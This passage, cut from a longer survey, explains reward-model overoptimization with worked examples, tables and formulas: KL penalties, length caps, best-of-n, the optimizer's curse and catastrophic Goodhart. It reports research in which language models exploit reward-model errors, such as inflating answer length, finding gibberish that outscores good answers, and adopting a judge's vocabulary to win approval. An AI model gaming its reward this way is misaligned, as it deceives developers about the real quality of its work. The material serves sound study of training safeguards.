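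In a related 2019 study, Carlos Ponce and others, including Xiao and Kreiman, used XDream with electrodes in the visual areas of macaque monkeys. Xiao and Kreiman report that the bred images made cells respond more strongly than a large set of natural images did. So a real neuron can respond most strongly to an image unlike the natural pictures an experimenter would think to show, although we can't tell from this result whether the response would keep rising.

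Real cells are also noisy, and may respond differently to the same picture each time. A search can therefore favor a picture that happened to get an unusually strong response. When Xiao and Kreiman added this kind of noise to their artificial units, every search method they compared did worse, and one often failed to find a strong picture. The breeding method tolerated the noise at least as well as the others. For a noisy receiver, even a perfectly accurate average response curve would overstate how close a short search could get to the peak.

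In a 2019 study of mice, Edgar Walker and others took a different approach. They fit a network to predict how cells respond, then searched for the image with the highest predicted response. This makes the search faster, because researchers can calculate the slopes of an artificial network but not those of a brain. But the search may find images that exploit errors in the network rather than images the mouse's cells prefer. Xiao and Kreiman point out that comparing the two approaches requires testing how strongly the original system responds to images found using a substitute network.

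### An image for a predicted face area

No living brain saw the winning images in a more recent experiment. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, searched a model that predicts brain scans. TRIBE v2, developed at Meta, takes in the internal activity of a network trained on video and predicts the activity of about 20,000 points on the surface of the human brain. Bladon and Bent chose one brain area at a time and adjusted a still image, over 3,000 steps of gradient ascent, to maximize

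average predicted response in the chosen area − average predicted response elsewhere − 0.001 × strength of the pattern in the image

The model's predictions for different areas are correlated, so without the first subtraction the search tended to find images that excited much of the brain at once. The second subtraction discouraged fine, unnatural textures. Bladon and Bent repeated the search five times for each of seven areas, with different random starts. The table gives the highest predicted response for five of the areas, in units of roughly one standard deviation of the brain signal.

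| Area | Known to respond to | Predicted response | Appearance of the winning images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small tilted edges | 0.155 | Dense small edges and swirls |
| V4 | Curves and fragments of shapes | 0.292 | Larger, more organized curves |
| MT | Movement | 0.490 | Streaks, as in a photograph of something moving fast |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | 0.339 | Eyes, noses and jaws in varying arrangements |
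| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | 0.266 | Parallel straight lines |

Most of these winning images exaggerate something the area is known to respond to. For example, the streaks suggest movement, even though the search could produce only still images. The images for the place area are much harder to recognize. They contain straight lines, as buildings do, but Bladon and Bent do not interpret them as scenes, and someone who saw only these lines would struggle to guess what the area is for.

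The winning image for the face area produced a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 that the model predicted for a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face scored 0.039, and random noise scored slightly below zero. The bred image for the CaffeNet unit beat the best photograph by a smaller factor, about 1.8, but that photograph was the best of 1.4 million, whereas Bladon and Bent used a single portrait. A search through many portraits would probably have found one that scored higher than 0.080, which would have narrowed the gap.

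When the search could use colour, the winning image scored 0.343, barely above the grey one, and looked less natural, with a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent think that the texture raised the score through quirks of the underlying video network. They prefer the grey result as a measure of how strongly the model responds to faces, because a search limited to grey has fewer ways to exploit such quirks.

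A high score also did not reliably indicate which image looked most like a face. The clearest face Bladon and Bent obtained did not have the highest predicted response, so an optimizer that kept only the highest-scoring image would have discarded it. Bladon and Bent advise picking a representative image by eye.

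## Limits on outputs and penalties for leaving the training range

In Kamo's simulations, the elements of a signal rose to the highest value the program allowed, or settled lower if exaggeration carried a penalty. AI developers also cap what a system can produce and subtract points when its outputs stray too far from familiar ones. An optimizer goes to an extreme only if it can produce one and nothing stops it sooner, so predicting what it will select requires knowing the limits and penalties as well as the generalization gradient.

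### Hard caps

Suppose the café owner's formula predicts a higher rating for every extra gram of sugar, and the spreadsheet tool may use at most 150 grams per litre. The tool will recommend 150 grams, or 300 if the owner raises the cap to 300, because the highest predicted rating on an open-ended gradient like this one is always at the cap. If the predicted rating instead peaks at 110 grams, the tool will recommend 110 under either cap.

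A cap of 100 grams would hide this difference, because the tool would recommend 100 grams whichever formula it used. A result at the cap shows only that the score was still rising there. The simplest way to learn more is to raise the cap and search again.

The most familiar limit on text output is a cap on answer length. Reward models often favour longer answers, so a model trained against one may learn to write longer answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured this effect in two sizes of the language model Qwen3. They trained each size for 400 steps against a reward model, capping answers at 4,096 tokens, and then counted the tokens in its answers to two standard benchmarks.

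| Model | Test questions | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 1,139 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | 1,171 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 |

The answers at least doubled in length, but on average they stayed well short of the cap. Length grew throughout training, so the final averages don't show whether it would have leveled off below the cap or continued up to it. The longer answers did not always score better. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, the smaller model's score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

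A tighter cap can determine the length almost by itself. In another comparison, Li and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems, checking its answers with a program instead of a reward model. On problems from a hard competition, its solutions averaged 12,885 tokens after ordinary training, 6,684 after training with a cap of about 8,000, and 3,419 with a cap of about 4,000. In both capped runs, the average was a little over 80% of the cap. Accuracy fell from 41.0% to 34.8% with the looser cap and 32.5% with the tighter one. On an easier set of problems, the same caps cut the length by about half and three quarters but hardly affected accuracy.

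Other limits on output length make no apparent difference. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes five training runs of one model with a limit of 10,240 tokens. With the standard training method, average answer lengths ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens, so raising the limit would probably have changed little.

Optimizing against a reward model can make answers shorter as well as longer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a language model's answers to AlpacaEval questions averaged 668 tokens before training. The average rose to 729 tokens when the model trained against a reward model on chat prompts, but fell to 400 when it trained on maths prompts.

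Scores can also change irregularly with length. Zhang and colleagues' searches found gibberish that a reward model scored above good answers. They cut some of this gibberish to shorter lengths and scored the pieces. Up to 1,792 tokens, every piece scored below the average for good answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the average score jumped from about 7 to more than 30. A cap of 1,792 tokens would have blocked these particular texts, and a gradient measured only up to that length would not have predicted their high scores. A search designed for the shorter limit might still have found other high-scoring gibberish.

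### Every possible one-token answer

A tight enough limit on output length allows every option to be checked. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant scoring about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others. Because the search was exhaustive, any oddity in the top-scoring answers comes from the scores rather than from a failure to find the maximum.

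Many of the highest-scoring answers were sensible. A small reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first, "felicity" just below it, and "love" in lower case below both. It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another reward model from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama 3.2, scored "freedom" above "love" and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The two models differed even more in their lowest scores, which the first gave mainly to slurs and words about violence, and the second mainly to fragments of computer code.

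In all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few scored far above the rest, so one could learn little about the highest-scoring token from a random sample. More common words also tended to score higher, even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were. They suspect that reward models inherit this bias from the language models they are built on.

In a separate comparison, Christian and colleagues had the reward models rank thousands of people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had already ranked. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between the models and the visitors it was only 0.29. The visitors were not a representative group, and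 they saw pictures of the items, so some disagreement is expected. But two optimizers that use different reward models can reach different extremes, even when the developers of both models were aiming at human preferences.

The models also ranked "Black people" thousands of places lower than the visitors did. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear often in the harmful texts that reward models learn to reject. A system that optimizes such a score could learn to avoid these names even where they belong.

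Allowing longer answers raised the top score and changed the kind of answer that won. The best single token scored about 4.6 under the small Gemma model. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search that repeatedly swaps one token for another, guided by the reward model's slopes. With two or three tokens, the search reached about 9.0 by putting "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, and 9.4 by putting a pair of asterisks before "LIFE". The asterisks mark bold type, so part of the gain may have come from formatting.

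When the question no longer asked for one word, a longer search reached 9.7 with a text that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Going from one token to three doubled the score, but going from three to about a sentence added little. This comparison is rough because the question changed and the longer searches were not exhaustive. Still, the length cap had clearly prevented some ungrammatical output, since a one-word answer has little room for it.

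### Squashing the score

Developers sometimes squash scores into a limited range, so that an extremely high score counts for little more than a fairly high one. They often use the tanh function, which rises steeply near zero and levels off just below 1. Tanh never reverses the order of two scores, so it doesn't move a maximum or create one where the score keeps rising.

Squashing becomes important when distance from familiar outputs is penalized. Suppose x is both the score and this distance, and we subtract a penalty of 0.05x².

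| x | x − 0.05x² | tanh(x) − 0.05x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 1.6 | 1.47 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| 15 | 3.75 | −10.25 |

The raw score rises by one point per unit of distance. The penalty rises more slowly than that until x = 10, so an optimizer stops there. The squashed score is close to its maximum by x = 2, and an optimizer stops near x = 1.6.

Squashing the score also makes the optimum less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Halving the penalty to 0.025x² moves the optimum from 10 to 20 for the raw score, but only from about 1.6 to 1.9 for the squashed score. This is useful because usually nobody knows the right penalty.

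However, squashing can discard important information. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a program that trades shares. If its score levels off for large gains and losses, a ruinous loss scores only slightly worse than a large one.

### KL divergence and the penalized optimum

A distance penalty for text needs some measure of how far a model has moved. The usual choice is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after optimization. If b(y) is the probability of output y under the base distribution and p(y) is its probability after optimization, then

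KL(p, b) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/b(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs and is measured in nats. If training raises the share of a model's answers that begin with a greeting from 50% to 90% and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training instead makes the model always give one particular answer that it used to give once in a million times, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

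Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how developers use this measure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a language model against a reward model. They look for the distribution p that maximizes

average score − β × KL(p, b)

The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. The penalty addresses this only indirectly, because it keeps the model close to its base distribution, which may differ from the reward model's training range.

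The best distribution has a simple formula. Write s(y) for the score of output y, and define a new distribution

q(y) = b(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives s(y) = β ln[q(y)/b(y)] + β ln Z. When we substitute this for the score in the quantity to be maximized, the base probabilities cancel and leave

β ln Z − β × KL(p, q)

The first term doesn't depend on p. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is p = q, which is proportional to base(y) × exp(score(y)/β). This is the softmax choice rule with each option weighted by its base probability. A large β here keeps choices close to the base distribution, whereas in the earlier softmax formula a large β made choices more decisive.

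Now let each output be a number x, let the base distribution be a standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and let the score be x itself. The optimum is proportional to

exp(−x²/2) × exp(x/β)

which is a normal distribution with the same width and a mean of 1/β. At β = 0.5 the mean moves 2 standard deviations, to a region that held about 2% of the original outputs. At β = 0.1 it moves 10 standard deviations, to outputs that the base model would practically never have produced. The penalty has stopped the optimizer from going on forever, but it has only replaced one arbitrary limit with another, because the developer's choice of β decides where it stops.

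The penalty in the squashing example was a special case of this. With β = 0.1, the most likely output maximizes x − 0.05x², which is why both calculations give 10. If the developer first squashes the score with tanh, the most likely output is about 1.6.

The penalty weight β matters much less when the score has an interior peak. Suppose the score is −(x − 1)²/2, which peaks at 1. The optimal mean is then 1/(1 + β), which is 0.67 at β = 0.5, 0.91 at β = 0.1, and never above 1 however weak the penalty is.

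The optimum depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different trained models. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores.

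Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) describes training a model on maths problems without one, but with a penalty for overlong answers. A program checked the answers, so the model had no learned score to exploit. A forecast that assumed a KL penalty would still have been wrong about that system.

### When a KL penalty does not hold

The formula for the optimum works only if Z is finite, which depends on how often the base model produces outputs with extreme scores. If scores are normally distributed, high scores are rare enough that Z is always finite. Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. With such a distribution, an optimizer can make the average score arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

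For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and the optimizer raises this chance to 10/t without otherwise changing the model's behaviour.

| Threshold t | Chance under the base distribution | Chance after optimization | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | About 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | About 15 | 0.02 |
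| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million trillion | 0.001% | About 15 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, only one output in 100,000 comes from the extreme region, but its score is so high that the average rises as much as in the first row. If the extreme scores are errors by the reward model, the optimizer has gained 15 points without improving its outputs. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They claim only that such solutions exist and that a KL penalty does not rule them out, not that training must reach one.

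Penalties work better when errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and error, each with a standard normal distribution. The penalized optimum then raises the mean of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, the average score rises by 4 points, 2 of which come from better true quality.

The independence condition is hard to meet. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of outputs whose quality is between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but among outputs that score above 6, mediocre ones with large errors outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one.

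Kwa and colleagues checked which case applies in practice by examining the scores of two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. A test with random strings of tokens was less clear but also consistent with light tails. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it just 1% of the time would give a model a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The average score would rise by only about 0.02, so a KL penalty would easily discourage this.

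These results make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the models tested, though a stronger search might have found higher scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't explain why other researchers found that optimizing against a reward model eventually makes outputs worse. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause this, so Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent.

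### Bounded scores and length penalties in training

The training runs in which Qwen3's answers doubled in length already used a bounded score. Li and colleagues subtracted the reward model's score for a reference answer from its score for the new one, then squashed the difference into the range from 0 to 1. They also applied a KL penalty with β = 0.001. At that setting, raising the average score from 0 to 1 would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of up to 1,000 nats. The penalty should be scaled to the range of the bounded score, and this one was weak enough to allow much longer answers.

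Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used the same reward model and squashing method. Without any length control, their two models' outputs grew by only about 10%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens and from 6,571 to 7,199. These counts include the models' reasoning before the answer, whereas Li's models answered without reasoning first. Neither experiment included a run with the unsquashed score, so they don't show how much of the difference, if any, is due to squashing.

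Limiting how much the score can rise doesn't protect qualities that the score doesn't measure. Even where length barely changed, the larger of the two models rose from 47.5 to 80.6 on a test of creative writing but fell from 53.0 to 40.1 on a test of following precise instructions.

A more direct remedy is to penalize length, but this can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token. As they strengthened the penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 tokens to 170. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Checking only length would have missed both changes. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth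 and colleagues argue that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident.

How a penalty is applied to the score also matters. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty let their model easily gain points by writing very short answers, whatever their quality. They instead divided each score by a number that grows with length, so a worthless answer gains nothing by being short. Their larger Qwen3 model's answers then averaged 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard, almost the same as before training, and it scored slightly higher than the model whose answers had doubled in length.

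Weng and colleagues found a remaining flaw in Li's method. Training compares several answers to the same prompt, encouraging those that score above the group's average and discouraging the rest. Suppose the average is 0.70 and a long answer scores 0.72. If bonuses for short answers raise the average to 0.74, training will discourage the long answer, even though its quality was above average. When Weng and colleagues applied Li's method to stored answers with graded scores, about 12% switched between being encouraged and discouraged.

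Their own method first selects answers to encourage based only on their quality, then gives the shorter ones an extra boost. It cut answer length by about 30% while keeping 98% to 102% of the improvement from training. Two other methods, including Li's, kept 68% to 76% of the improvement at a similar length.

Some developers expect to keep adjusting the score during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a language model, reports that correcting a reward model's bias towards longer outputs in advance often failed to keep the bias from returning. The developers watched for outputs growing longer during training and recalibrated the reward model when they did. What an optimizer selects then depends partly on what the developers notice during training, which no curve measured beforehand can include.

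### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

KL divergence responds weakly when an optimizer makes a nearly impossible output merely rare. Chi-squared divergence, which averages (p(y)/b(y) − 1)² over the base distribution, responds much more strongly. In the second row of the heavy-tail table, KL divergence is 0.02, while chi-squared divergence is about a million. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) describe an earlier method that uses chi-squared divergence to restrain best-of-n. The method prevents accuracy from falling as n grows, but they consider it too conservative because it also rejects unfamiliar answers that are better.

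Yu, Wu and Block instead adjust the score of each answer separately, subtracting more when the answer seems unfamiliar to the reward model. They call this caution. It is a form of pessimism, which here means assuming that a score is too high when little evidence supports it. The conservative models for robot and material design served a similar purpose, but their pessimism was built into the learned score, whereas this method leaves the reward model unchanged.

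To measure unfamiliarity, Yu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's typical answers. The prediction should be accurate for answers like those in its training data and poor for others. The adjusted score is

reward model's score − λ × squared prediction error

and λ sets the strength of the pessimism. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, then tested it on that collection and two harder ones. For each question, a small Llama model wrote 512 answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the selected answer was correct.

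| Test | Reward model alone | Unfamiliarity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

Pessimism improved selection on all three tests. On the two harder ones, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Pessimism can limit the harm from a misleading score, but it can't supply the missing information about quality.

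On GSM8K, accuracy varied little across a fairly wide range of pessimism strengths. In a separate set of runs, accuracy was 71.2% with the reward model alone, 76.0% with a weight of 0.4 on unfamiliarity, and between 80% and 81% with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Larger versions of the second network predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but generally led to worse answers being selected, apparently because they also predicted that activity well on unfamiliar answers.

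Some of the improvement may have come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and lacked the required final line. Pessimism moved it down to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th place to first. The second network was trained on answers that usually followed the format, so an answer that didn't would count as unfamiliar even if its reasoning was sound. Penalizing unfamiliar answers is useful when unusual formatting tends to accompany mistakes, but it could also lower the rank of a correct answer that takes an unusual approach.

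Yu and colleagues selected only from answers that the language model had already written. A search that could write any text could look for one that the reward model overrates and the second network scores as familiar. The second network is also learned, and its errors might be as exploitable as the reward model's.

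## How the amount and kind of search change what is selected

What an optimizer selects depends on how many options it examines and how it finds them, as well as on its score function and constraints. Yu and colleagues chose from 512 answers to each question. If they had chosen from only ten, there would often have been no badly overrated answer to pick.

### Best-of-n on two curves

The table shows what best-of-n selects from a standard normal base distribution under two score functions. The first is x itself, an open-ended gradient. The second is the curve from the example of Spence's theory, which has an interior peak at −0.35.

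| n | Average winner when the score is x | Average distance of the winner from the peak at −0.35 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | About 0.12 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | About 0.013 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | About 0.001 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | About 0.000001 | 12.82 |

A larger n always produces a more extreme winner on the open-ended gradient, although each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before. On the peaked curve, a larger n only brings the winner closer to −0.35.

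The KL divergence is the same for both curves because it depends only on n. Write F for the share of base outputs that score below a given output. That output wins if one draw produces it and the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its base probability density by nFⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nFⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. Among winners, ln F averages −1/n, which gives

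KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for the KL divergence is exact when no two outputs can tie or repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound for language models, whose outputs can repeat. For example, if a model gives its highest-scoring answer half the time, best-of-n can at most make it give that answer every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), however large n is.

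Selecting an output 3.24 standard deviations from the mean can give the same KL divergence, 5.91 nats, as selecting one almost exactly at −0.35. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, not how far the selected output has moved along any one property.

### What sampling cannot reach

Best-of-n can return only an output that the base model produced. It would need about 10²³ draws for the winner to average 10 on the open-ended gradient. Gradient ascent doesn't depend on how likely an output is, so it could get from 0 to 10 in ten steps of length 1.

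Reinforcement learning also samples from a model, but it updates the model along the way, so later samples come from a shifted distribution. A crude imitation is to run best-of-10, move the centre of the distribution to the winner, and repeat. Each round raises the centre by 1.54 on average, so seven rounds, or 70 draws, take it past 10.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an ordinary language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so the base model can usually already produce any output that training reaches. In practice, training can make an extremely rare output common.

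Wahi also considers a search over prompts, in which an optimizer repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well. In one system that looked for defects, a rewritten prompt led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then approved 80.0% of the model's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. The change to the prompt was easy to read, but its effect would have been hard to predict from the text.

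### The optimizer's curse

Even when scores are right on average, the highest one is usually too high. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will be disappointed on average, even though no single estimate was biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In a 2007 correction, they replaced some of their simulated figures but confirmed that the expected disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. Errors then have less influence on which option is picked.

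When the options do differ in quality, the curse reduces the benefit of searching without eliminating it. Let each output's true quality and the error in its score be independent and standard normal. The winner's score and quality then average:

| n | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

With more search, the score overstates the selected output's quality by more and more, a form of the optimizer's curse, but that quality also keeps rising. As with a KL penalty, more search can make the selected output worse only if the score's errors are related to quality or have a different distribution.

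The curse also draws a search towards options whose scores are unreliable. Suppose 90 familiar options and 10 unfamiliar ones are all worth 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar options and 2 for the unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar option has the highest score about 95% of the time. This happens because the score function is less accurate about unfamiliar options, even though it doesn't favour them on average.

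### Moving far and getting worse

How far an optimizer moves does not determine whether it does great harm or none. Wahi illustrates this with a model that has five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

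Score A overrates two rare outputs, and score B overrates the most common one. Best-of-n then gives these results:

| n | True quality with A | KL with A | True quality with B | KL with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 3.35 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 5.25 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

With score A, eight draws more than double the average quality, because they usually include the excellent output c and rarely include e. A hundred draws usually include d or e, and average quality falls below its starting level. With score B, quality collapses almost immediately, even though the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. A KL limit of 1.2 nats would have stopped the search near its best point with score A but would not have prevented the collapse with score B.

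When an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of n samples, an error confined to the top-scoring fraction p of base outputs starts to dominate the selection when n is around 1/p. The chance that the selected output comes from that fraction is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% at n = 1/p.

### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard early measurements of how true quality changes as a search continues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold score.

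The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that its change from the starting level fitted

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α reflects how useful the score is at first, and β reflects how quickly it becomes misleading.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws to reach, while returning to the starting level would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n can be relatively safe simply because going too far takes so many draws.

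Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger reward models and more training data generally led to higher gold scores and less decline. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller reward model's score instead of KL divergence. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different kinds of search, though it works well within one kind. A KL penalty had much the same effect as ending training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this last result may depend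 on their training settings.

They also calculated that if developers collect new judgements and retrain the reward model k times along the way, the final gold score should be higher by βd ln k, provided α and β stay the same. In Kamo's simulations, retraining carried signals further out because each new network learned to accept the latest winner. Here the retrained reward model learns from new gold judgements of the outputs, so it can learn that the latest winners are bad.

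The formula for reinforcement learning also fits some methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality and found that this formula had half the typical error of a quadratic one. Quality can therefore rise and then fall even when there is no explicit score to search.

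### Does quality always peak once?

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem stating that, as n grows, the average true quality of best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but it is only one of the four patterns the theorem allows.

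The theorem is stated for any true quality that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Suppose we rank outputs by their learned score. The bottom 50% have a true quality of 0, the next 49% have a quality of 1, the next 0.99% have a quality of 0, and the top 0.01% have a quality of 1. The average quality under best-of-n then rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.92 at n = 5, falls to 0.10 at n = 1,000, and rises again to 1.00 at n = 100,000. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-n if true quality itself changes direction no more than once as the learned score increases. This may often be a reasonable assumption, but a developer who relies on it should check it.

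When true quality has a single peak, a developer can look for it with HedgeTune, a method proposed by Khalaf and colleagues. It uses a sample of outputs with both learned and true scores to calculate the number of draws, n, at which quality stops improving. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks among n outputs by the softmax rule instead of always taking the highest score. In one test, the learned score was perfect for 95% of a model's 60,000 responses to a prompt and ranked the top 5% in reverse. At n = 50, there is a 92% chance that at least one draw falls in that top 5%. From about that point, a well-chosen softmax rule gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

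They also trained small reward models on comparisons, including some in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Some of these models were useful up to a point. Others were at odds with true quality from the start, so the best setting was to ignore them and use the base distribution.

### Rubrics and robots

Many developers now train language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive judge, scored its answers during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark.

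Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The training judge was therefore overstating quality by about 40 percentage points, although quality had fallen only about 3 points from its peak. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

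The stronger judge is imperfect too. A bias that grew as the answers changed could make its score fall while the other score rose, although a constant bias could not. Yang and colleagues also found that the answers had become more uniform and template-like, which supports their view that quality declined.

As a remedy, they randomly left out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on any one of them. With half left out, the late average rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science, though quality on science still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the original run at its peak would have worked better than this remedy, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much.

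Best-of-n is also used to control robots. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot model propose up to 75 short movements at a time and used a simulator to choose the best. They added errors to the simulator, such as wrong positions for objects. The robot's tasks were also simulated, but without these errors.

Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An error-free simulator raised it to 49.8%. More search helped on average but made results much worse on some tasks. On a task where the robot had to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only ten attempts.

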